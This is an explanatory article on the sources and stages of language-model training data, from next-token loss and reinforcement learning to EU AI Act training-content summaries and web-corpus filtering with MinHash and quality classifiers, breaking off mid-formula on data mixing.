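# Where the training data of leading language models comes from, and what each source does to the model

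## How a language model is trained and where each kind of data enters

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do agents that write software or search the web for users. Developers start with a network that has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They run data through it in batches and, after each batch, change the parameters slightly to improve the output. Because the model learns to predict this way rather than from rules written by people, what it knows and how it behaves depend heavily on the data.

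The data comes from five sources: web and published text, paid raters and writers, domain experts, users' conversations and reactions, and text that other models generate. Developers use these sources at different stages of training because each stage needs data in a different form.

Most of the counts below come from Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data for every training stage along with the models, which the leading companies do not do. Olmo 3 is small by current standards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, gives fewer details about data but describes the stages at a scale closer to that of the leading models.

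### Tokens and the next-token loss

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Before training, a program cuts all text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which for DeepSeek-V4 has about 128,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. The training program then looks up the probability of the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

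loss = −log p(next token | the tokens before it)

The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Take the sentence "Paris is in France", with each word as one token and with invented probabilities:

| Tokens so far | Next token | Probability | Loss (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | Paris | 0.01 | 4.6 |
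| Paris | is | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Paris is | in | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| Paris is in | France | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The losses add up to 9.7, or about 2.4 per token. Training adjusts the parameters to lower this total. If the model later gives "France" a probability of 0.90, the loss on that token falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The model learns to associate Paris with France because that helps it continue sentences about Paris, and it learns grammar, style and common errors the same way. Training on a page that read "Paris is in Belgium" would likewise raise the probability of "Belgium".

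### Pretraining and mid-training

Pretraining applies this loss to as much text as the developer can collect and clean. Web and published text is the main source. Each training example is a stretch of one document, or of several joined end to end. For Olmo 3, each stretch was 8,192 tokens long, and the full mixture held 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Web pages made up 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code 6.9%, with the rest from mathematical web pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on 33 trillion tokens. Pretraining also uses most of the computing power, more than 90% of the total for Olmo 3. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

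Mid-training keeps the same loss as pre-training and changes the mixture of data. Each example is still a piece of text, but it is much more likely to be a maths problem with a worked solution, a question with its answer, or a long chain of reasoning. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens. About 57.5 billion of them came from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic, meaning that a model generated the text. The rest came from selected web pages, PDFs and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual size of mid-training at 100 to 500 billion tokens, but the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists one trillion for Nvidia's Nemotron-4, out of nine trillion training tokens in total.

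One reason for mid-training, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, is that it instils habits that reinforcement learning can later strengthen, such as checking a result or backtracking from a dead end. The guide cites a study, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to the text rich in reasoning that Qwen models saw in mid-training.

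### Supervised fine-tuning

Everything after mid-training goes by the name of post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. An example is now a pair: a prompt and a complete answer, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model still predicts the next token, but only the tokens of the answer count. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes out both objectives, which in terms of loss come to:

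pretraining: −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), summed over every token of a text x

supervised fine-tuning: −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the answer y to a prompt x

If the prompt is "Where is Paris?" and the answer is "Paris is in France", the loss is calculated only on the answer, so the model learns to respond to the question rather than to write it.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons at length before answering, trained on about 2.27 million such examples. People had to write the answers for the first chat models because, as Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no model could produce good enough ones. Other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers for Olmo 3 Think. About 83,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, so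 a single example can combine a user's question with a model's answer.

### Preferences and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on examples trains a model to imitate the answers in the data by making them more probable, but it doesn't directly show the model which other answers would be worse. Preference data does. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and paid raters, users or a model may judge which answer is better. Some developers use these pairs to train a reward model, which then scores new answers. Others adjust the language model directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

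Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 preference pairs without using a judge to compare the answers in each pair. They had a fairly strong model, Qwen3 32B, write every preferred answer and a very weak one, Qwen3 0.6B, write every rejected answer. They also compared training a model to imitate the preferred answers with training it to prefer them. They started from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Further fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, while training the model to prefer those same answers to the weak model's raised it to 72.9. The gains were in mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and code, while the score for following precise instructions dropped from 79.7 to 75.2. The team conjectures that the model had already trained on better answers than these, so copying them made it worse, but it could still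 learn from the contrast with the bad answers.

In reinforcement learning, each training example is a prompt and a way to score whatever the model writes, with no sample answer to imitate. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two reach the right result. Each correct attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, for a mean of 0.25. In the version used to train Olmo 3, the training program subtracts the mean from each score, so the correct attempts receive +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. It then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the program drops such groups.

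Olmo 3 Think used 104,869 prompts at this stage. An automatic verifier compared mathematics results with known answers and ran tests on code. Another language model scored open-ended chat responses from 0 to 1. Domain experts matter most at this stage because they write hard problems and grading rubrics and build simulated workplaces. *DeepSeek-V4* describes using the model being trained to score tasks that no simple program can check, guided by rubrics, and reports needing only a small set of human annotations.

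In fine-tuning, an example gives the model a target for every token of the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model gets one score for a whole attempt, which for Olmo 3 averages more than 10,000 tokens. But that score has the advantage of being based on the model's own output. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* illustrates this with admissions of ignorance. Example answers that say "I don't know" teach a model to decline certain questions at a certain rate, but the people who assembled them could not know what this particular model knows. A score on the model's own attempts can reflect what it knows. The essay still leaves open whether good models need reinforcement learning at all, because once one model has a skill, others can acquire much of it by imitating its text.

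### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is any training data that a model generated. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The two overlap when a student trains on text that its teacher generated, as in Olmo 3's fine-tuning on answers from QwQ-32B.

Using synthetic data does not always mean distilling the model that wrote it. The rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B are synthetic, but Olmo 3 learned to avoid them. Test cases that a model writes for a programming problem are also synthetic, and are used only to check answers. When a model rewrites a web page into a set of questions, the facts come mostly from the page and the wording from the rewriter. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* therefore describes training on generated text as both a reuse of existing data and a distillation of the generator's behaviour.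 Distillation also does not require the teacher to write anything. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. DeepSeek's developers used this method to merge more than ten specialist models into the final DeepSeek-V4, in place of the last round of reinforcement learning in their previous recipe.

Synthetic data became practical in post-training only when models were good enough to generate it. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert places that threshold at the level of GPT-4 and regards Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as too unreliable. People still set objectives, build benchmarks and work on the hardest and newest problems, according to the publisher Manning's summary of Lambert's book chapter.

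| Source | Form of the data | Training stage | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and published text | Documents, books, code | Pretraining; part of mid-training | Knowledge and command of language |
| Paid raters and writers | Example answers; comparisons between answers | Supervised fine-tuning; preference training; reward models | Manner of answering, including tone and refusals |
| Domain experts | Hard problems, rubrics, training environments | Mostly reinforcement learning | Skill at specialised work |
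| Users | Prompts, conversations, ratings | All of post-training | Fit to what people ask for and like |
| Other models | Rewritten text, worked solutions, answers, scores, token probabilities | Mid-training and all of post-training; some pretraining | Skills at low cost, along with the generator's habits |

### Why the number of tokens is a poor measure of influence

Web and published text make up nearly all of a model's data by token count. Mid-training accounted for less than 2% of the tokens that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had seen by the end of that stage, yet it raised the model's mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8 and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9. Some of that gain probably reflects narrow preparation, since one mid-training source consists of new problems modelled on the training questions of MATH, a benchmark that forms part of the mathematics score. Some may also come from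 the training schedule, because models tend to improve when developers make the updates smaller towards the end. Ettinger and colleagues tested for this with short trial runs. In one, half the tokens were multiple-choice questions that a model had written from Reddit threads. The resulting model scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, than one trained for equally long on web text alone. The content of late data therefore has its own effect, though in that trial it was much smaller than the gains in mathematics and code.

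The number of examples is an even poorer guide to the effect of reinforcement learning, because training on the same prompts can keep changing the model. After the first release of Olmo 3 Think, the team continued the run on the 32-billion-parameter model from 750 to 2,300 steps without adding any prompts. Its score on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and its score on a benchmark of chat quality fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

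The late stages of training do not improve every ability. Across supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the original reinforcement learning run, the same model's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, stayed between 85.2 and 85.4, while its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 66.2 to 72.5. Broad knowledge still seems to come mostly from the trillions of tokens of pretraining.

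A score can have the widest reach of all, because it applies to every attempt the model makes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that from GPT-5.1 onwards the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. "Nerdy", an optional personality, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate nearly eighty times that in other responses. The reward score meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI had applied it only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the mentions rose in nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

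Imitation then probably helped preserve the habit. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning become examples for later training. The evidence for the loop is circumstantial, since OpenAI reports no training run that differed only in leaving those examples out. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers when OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never offered it, used the words more often. GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI resorted to an instruction in its coding tool to limit the mentions.

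## What developers disclose about the data behind current models

Developers publish their fullest statements about the data behind commercial models because European law requires them to. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose AI model, a category that includes the language models behind chatbots and agents, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Providers must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The requirement also covers providers that give their models away under open licences.

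The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office can now fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training together, from pretraining to post-training. For text, providers choose one of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They then describe six categories of source:

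- **Public datasets** are collections that anyone can download free of charge, such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Providers must name each one that exceeds 3% of all the public data they used in the same medium. A developer with 2 trillion tokens of public text would have to name every dataset above 60 billion tokens.
- **Private datasets** need little detail. For content under licence from rights holders, a "yes" and the type of medium are enough. Providers must name other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge.
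- **Crawled data** is what the provider's own programs, called crawlers, download from websites. Providers must name the crawlers, give the period of collection and list the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content. Small companies may list fewer.
- **User data** includes interactions with the model and with the provider's other products.
- **Synthetic data** includes distillation and feedback from AI models. Providers must name the general-purpose models that generated it if those are on the market, and describe any others. They need not report models that merely cleaned or labelled existing data.
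- **Other sources** take in everything else, such as scanned print, labels from hired annotators and human feedback for reinforcement learning.

Work by paid raters, writers and domain experts therefore has no category of its own, and a provider can cover all of it in a sentence or two under "other sources".

### What six developers reported

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, follow the template. So do Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Muse Spark. SpacexAI, formerly xAI, filed its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) and updated it for Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of the same model. DeepSeek (2026) published a model card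 for DeepSeek-V4 in its own format, with about a page on data.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Pro family | Muse Spark | Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4 (model card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text size band | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion | Not given |
| Named public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl; others, unnamed, from GitHub and Hugging Face | None | None, but mentions public Facebook and Instagram posts | None, but mentions posts on X | None |
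| Crawler and crawl period | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 | Link to a list of crawlers; no start date | Link to a page on crawlers; up to June 2026 | xAI Web Crawler, January 2024 to June 2026 | Not given |
| Licensed and private data | Partnerships that may include non-public archives; private datasets | Both | Private datasets on education, scientific reasoning and mathematics | Both | Both | Datasets under licence from third parties |
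| User data | ChatGPT, Codex and similar products | Feedback; chats and coding sessions that users share; employees' use of internal models | Google products, including Gemini Apps chats | Use of the model; Facebook and Instagram | Grok conversations; workflow data from the coding tool Cursor | Possibly a small part of the question-answer pairs |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6; unnamed internal and third-party models | Unnamed language, vision-language and speech-to-text models | Gemini 3 family; unnamed internal models | Unnamed | Grok 4.3; unnamed others | Not given |
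| Work by professionals | Experienced professionals, on knowledge work | None described | Data from Google's workforce | Outside vendors and staff who curate and enrich data | Employees and tutors | Question-answer pairs from the research team |
| Latest collection date | 6 August 2026 | July 2026 | January 2025 (knowledge cut-off) | June 2026 | June 2026, with later updates | Not given |

The size bands barely distinguish these models. All five companies that used the template chose the top band for text, which would include both a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 100 trillion. The dataset *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* records this choice for Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek-V4, trained on 33 trillion tokens according to its technical report, would also fall in the top band.

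The yes-or-no answers can mislead. OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with the model, but "Yes" for its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Probably nobody outside the company had used GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September 2026, so every earlier ChatGPT conversation had been with a different model. That would make the "No" literally true even though ChatGPT conversations went into the training data. Anthropic answered "Yes" to both questions about a model that was just as new. It was also the only one of the six to report using data from its own employees' work with unreleased models.

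OpenAI gives the most specific answer of the six on synthetic data. It names three models that generated data, all recent predecessors of GPT-6 Astra, including GPT-5.5, the model that kept mentioning goblins. SpacexAI likewise used Grok 4.3 to generate data for Grok 4.5. OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models", which it did not name, for subjects, languages and tasks where data is scarce. These may have included a competitor's chatbot, since OpenAI lists reasoning, coding and instruction following among the possible uses, but the third-party models could also have been specialised programs for translation or speech.

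Under "other sources", OpenAI described professionals who create examples of real office work, while Anthropic mentioned only "acquired physical texts", presumably printed books and other documents that it scanned. Anthropic may still hire experts or raters, because elsewhere in the same summary it lists preference data for reinforcement learning, without explaining who expressed the preferences. Meta answered "No" to other sources, although it had already said that "external vendor networks" curated and enriched its data.

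Some of the dates are also odd. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so it cannot have been crawling the web in March 2013. The date may refer to the age of the pages, or OpenAI may have acquired older crawls. Its latest data arrived four weeks before GPT-6 Astra went on sale, probably too late for most of pretraining, but the summary does not link any source to a stage of training.

DeepSeek's model card omits the number of pretraining tokens and the use of on-policy distillation, both of which the company's technical report covers. Anthropic also publishes short statements about the data for newer Claude models outside the template. On its transparency hub, Anthropic (2026) describes the data for Claude Opus 5.5 as a mix of public web information, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data, with no further breakdown.

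### How researchers in Dublin graded the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which splits the template into 242 criteria. A provider's name and its contact details, for example, are separate criteria. One evaluator gives each criterion 1, 0.5 or 0 points, weighted by importance, and a second evaluator checks the result. The points determine two grades, each from A+ to F. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find the information and understand it well enough to act on it, for instance to enforce a copyright.

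When the researchers searched in January 2026, they found four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI have since produced summaries, apparently because enforcement was approaching. Providers are supposed to publish a summary by the day a model reaches the EU market, but the first version of Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 2 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office could start imposing fines.

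In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026), AI Accountability Lab typically gave summaries a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. By early December, the lab's running index, *GPAI Training Transparency*, included 80 summaries, and the lab considered another 46 missing. It had graded 64 summaries and given 46 of them a C or C+ for transparency.

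| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | SpacexAI | C | C |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Summaries are missing for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, among others. The lab calls this list preliminary. Some gaps may be lawful, because models built on the same base can share a summary. Phi-4, at the bottom of the table, dates from December 2024, so Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish a proper summary for it.

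A middling grade does not prove that a provider broke the law either, because Blankvoort and colleagues score the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers who volunteer more. Simple data also makes a good grade easier to earn. Bria AI earned one of the best grades for an image model that it trained only on licensed content, and the template requires very little information about such content.

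The marks for individual sections can be debatable too. AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta 86% for transparency about user data, though its answer was little more than two ticks and "Data from 1st party services like Facebook and Instagram". The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 45% and faults it for not listing the services involved, although Anthropic explained under what conditions it uses a person's chats. The low marks for public datasets are easier to accept. AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives Google 7% in that section for a summary that barely differs from the one for Gemini 3 Pro. Google named only sectors such as education, government and law where it should have listed large datasets.

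### Providers' replies and the argument from trade secrecy

According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. The researchers also offered to discuss their findings with the four providers whose summaries they had found. Only the Swiss team behind Apertus had responded by the time they wrote. It accepted the faults they had identified and planned to take them into account in its next summary.

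Developers have taken the trade secrecy argument furthest in the United States. California has required them to publish high-level summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it unconstitutionally forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The company still later completed the European template, which is more detailed.

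To protect trade secrets, the European Commission designed the template to ask little about licensed data and not to require the exact mix of sources. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a critique by the digital-rights group Open Future, objects that the template's broad ranges leave too little detail to hold providers to account. Secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving out what the template does require, since the Commission had already considered it when setting those requirements.

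The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered the Act's rules for general-purpose models broadly, not just the summaries.

### What remains undisclosed

Domain names are the clearest omission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises rights holders a list of the top 10% of crawled domains, but in August the AI Accountability Lab found no provider that had identified the websites it crawled. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead describe kinds of site, such as research repositories and document-sharing services. They may be relying on a phrase in the Commission's notice that allows a "summarised narrative form", though the template calls for a list. Without the list, a publisher cannot tell from the summary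 whether its site was among the main sources.

Disclosures also omit dataset versions. Common Crawl regularly releases a new, dated collection of pages, and anyone can look up what a given release contains. OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl but not the releases they used, so outsiders cannot check for a particular page.

Developers keep the proportions of their sources secret, as the law allows, and this gap matters most for understanding the models. OpenAI's "Yes" to synthetic data would be correct whether it used a few thousand worked solutions or several trillion tokens of rewritten web text. The summaries also don't show when in training developers used each kind of data. The summary for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would not reveal a small mid-training mixture like the one that improved Olmo 3 so much in mathematics.

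The template also has no field for spending. None of the six documents shows what the developer paid for licences, expert work or the computing power to generate synthetic data, or how many people it hired to write and judge examples.

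## Turning web pages, books and code into a training corpus

Developers discard most of the web text they collect. The leading companies name their crawlers but say little about how they process the pages, so the best evidence comes from teams that published their methods. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) assembled DCLM-Pool, 240 trillion tokens of web text, and cut it down to a training set of 3.8 trillion. They also ran 416 experiments comparing versions of the data under standard training recipes, which gives an idea of how much each step helps. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted the documents left after every stage of a pipeline at the Chinese company Meituan. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report from the retailer JD.com on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, covers code and PDFs as well as web pages.

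A hypothetical blog post explains why most coasts have two high tides a day. It contains a few formulas, and the page around it has a menu, a cookie notice and an advert for boat shoes. The post must pass every step below to enter a training corpus.

### Crawling, extraction and cleaning

A crawler follows links from page to page and saves the HTML of each one. Open projects usually start from Common Crawl instead of running their own crawlers. DCLM-Pool holds everything Common Crawl gathered before 2023, about 200 billion documents averaging 1,200 tokens each. The crawler returns to many sites, so the archive may hold a dozen copies of the tides post.

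An extraction program has to find the main text in a page's HTML and drop the menus, notices and adverts. Common Crawl supplies pre-extracted text, but it still contains a lot of clutter. Li, Fang and colleagues trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the output of three extractors and scored them on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect answers. Their models scored 24.5 with trafilatura, 24.1 with resiliparse and 20.7 with Common Crawl's own text. They chose resiliparse because it runs eight times as fast as trafilatura. Several well-known open datasets, including C4 and RedPajama, used Common Crawl's text.

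The next step is to identify each document's language. A small classifier estimates it from words and fragments of words. Li, Zhou and colleagues keep a document if the classifier is more than 50% confident that it is English, while JD.com keeps English and Chinese. For an English corpus, this step alone removes most of the web. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that an English filter left 28.2% of the tokens in a random sample of DCLM-Pool.

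Simple rules then remove pages that look like spam, lists of keywords or broken text. Typical rules reject a page that repeats the same lines, has very few words or contains too few common words such as "the" and "of". They take little compute to run, even on billions of pages, but they can be wrong about unusual writing. One common rule rejects a page if its ratio of alphabetic characters is below 0.8, which could easily reject the tides post because of its formulas. Li, Zhou and colleagues lowered that limit to 0.26, dropped five other rules and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip this stage. Their revised rules kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, while the traditional rules would have kept 12.7 billion.

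### Finding near-duplicates with MinHash

Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a short fingerprint of each document, and identical documents have identical fingerprints. At Meituan this step reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, so more than three quarters of the documents were repeats.

Near-copies are harder to detect, because a new date or a different advert changes the fingerprint completely. The usual solution is MinHash, which splits each text into short overlapping runs of words, known as shingles, and estimates what share of the shingles two texts have in common. For example, with two-word shingles, "the moon pulls the sea" and "the moon pulls the ocean" share three out of five different shingles, so their similarity is 0.6.

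To estimate this without comparing the full lists, a program gives every shingle a pseudo-random number and records only the smallest number in each text. It repeats this with several sets of random numbers. Here are five sets, with the numbers simplified to ranks:

| Shingle | Found in | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the moon | A and B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
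| moon pulls | A and B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| pulls the | A and B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| the sea | A | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| the ocean | B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Smallest in A** | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Smallest in B** | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest numbers agree in sets 1, 2 and 4, which gives an estimate of 3/5. In each set, the lowest number is equally likely to fall on any of the five shingles, and the two texts agree exactly when it falls on one they share. Five sets happen to give the right answer here, but an estimate from so few is usually rough. JD.com uses shingles of seven words and 128 sets, which reduces the typical error to about 0.03 for very similar documents. It treats two documents as duplicates at a similarity of 0.9.

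That still leaves more than 10²⁰ possible pairs among 20 billion documents. Developers avoid most of the comparisons by cutting each document's list of smallest numbers into blocks and comparing only documents that share at least one whole block. With 16 blocks of eight numbers, for example, two documents with a similarity of 0.9 would almost certainly share a block, while a pair with a similarity of 0.5 would do so only 6% of the time. The program then groups the duplicates and keeps one document from each group.

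MinHash misses pages that follow one template but differ in their details, such as a salary calculator with a separate page for every US state. Li, Zhou and colleagues look for these pages by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Specialist texts on the same subject also have similar representations, so the team deletes a document only when it resembles several others. In the most similar group of pairs, this cut the rate of wrong matches from 37.5% to 28%, so the method still loses a lot of good text.

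### Scoring quality

The remaining pages are readable and mostly distinct, but many are dull or useless. Developers now usually train a classifier to rank them. Li, Fang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on top of their basic cleaning:

| Method | Score of the resulting model |
|---|---|
| No further filter | 27.5 |
| Keep pages that many other pages link to | 26.1 |
| Remove pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
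| Classifier that uses numerical representations of meaning | 27.2 |
| Ask a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keep pages that a small language model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Keep pages where the right words are among a small model's top choices | 29.2 |
| Simple word-based classifier (fastText) | 30.2 |

The simplest classifier worked best. It learned from about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half examples of good text. The best examples were popular answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by other models. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 when these examples were used to filter their training data, compared with 37.5 for a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and 35.7 for Wikipedia articles. Li, Fang and colleagues kept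 only the top 10% of documents, which worked better than keeping 15% or 20%.

The tides post would probably score well because it answers a question in plain language, but town council minutes would not, even if they were accurate. A classifier like this selects for a manner of writing as well as for quality, and Li, Zhou and colleagues object that it narrows the range of subjects. The three largest subject categories make up 48.2% of a sample of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus selected for educational value, compared with 26.5% in their own corpus, CuraWeb. They score documents on nine qualities, using a small model trained on GPT-4o's ratings of 500,000 pages. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on CuraWeb averaged 48.1 on ten benchmarks, compared with 46.3 for one trained for the same length on the DCLM data. The comparison covers the whole pipeline, so it does not show how much of the gain came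 from greater variety.

Developers use small trial runs to choose filters, but the results can be misleading. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on the DCLM data and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. Slightly increasing the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, changed which dataset looked better. When they used a learning rate far below normal, the small model's ranking of 23 datasets closely matched that of a carefully tuned model with a billion parameters. Li, Fang and colleagues had found that rankings carry over well from small models to larger ones, but they used the same training settings for every dataset.

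### Removing test questions

Benchmark questions circulate on the web, and a model trained on them can score well without having the skill being tested. Developers therefore search their training data for passages that overlap with known tests. Li, Fang and colleagues looked for pages that contained an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text and trained a new model. It scored 52.7 on MMLU, compared with 51.8 for the model trained without the deletions, so copied questions probably do not explain their dataset's good results. The search finds only close matches and would miss a reworded or translated question.

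Deleting too much is also a risk, because tests contain ordinary phrases and famous quotations. JD.com keeps a list of harmless phrases for its program to ignore.

### The funnel in numbers

Meituan's counts show where the documents go:

| After this step | Documents left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 184.9 billion | 100% |
| Removal of exact copies | 41.4 billion | 22.4% |
| Blocklist of spam and adult sites | 39.1 billion | 21.1% |
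| Cleaning rules | 34.2 billion | 18.5% |
| Model-based quality filter | 23.2 billion | 12.5% |
| MinHash | 8.0 billion | 4.3% |
| Removal of pages with the same meaning | 6.4 billion | 3.5% |

Duplicates make up most of the discarded data. Li, Zhou and colleagues selected a final corpus of 2 trillion tokens from the 6.4 billion documents, favouring informative pages and less common subjects.

The shares that Mohri and colleagues measured in their sample allow a rough estimate of how much of DCLM-Pool remains after the intermediate stages. Keeping only English would leave about 68 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens, and applying all the cleaning rules would leave about 31 trillion. Removing duplicates and keeping the top 10% of documents then produces the finished dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on this dataset, plus some code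 and mathematics, scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B, trained with 6.6 times as much computation, scored 66%.

### Choosing the mixture

The last step is to decide how often to sample each source. If code makes up 5% of the available text but has a sampling weight of 10%, it appears in training twice as often as its size would suggest.

Adding respected sources to web text does not always improve a model. Li, Fang and colleagues replaced a third of their web text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from the Stack Exchange forums. Scores rose by 1.4 to 2.2 points when the web text came from any of three older datasets, but fell by 1.2 points when it came from their own strict filter. Their tests mostly covered language and general knowledge, though, and they acknowledge that their models were weaker in code and mathematics.

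*Decouple Searching from Training* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off between general performance and performance on code and mathematics. With equal weights for all datasets, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 59.0 on general tests, 18.3 on code and 9.6 on mathematics. A mixture chosen by rule of thumb gave 58.1, 24.6 and 14.2.

Training a separate model for every possible mixture would cost far too much. Li, Zhao and colleagues instead train one model per dataset, all from the same starting point, and average their parameters:

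merged model = α₁Θ₁ + α₂Θ₂ + … + αₙΘₙ

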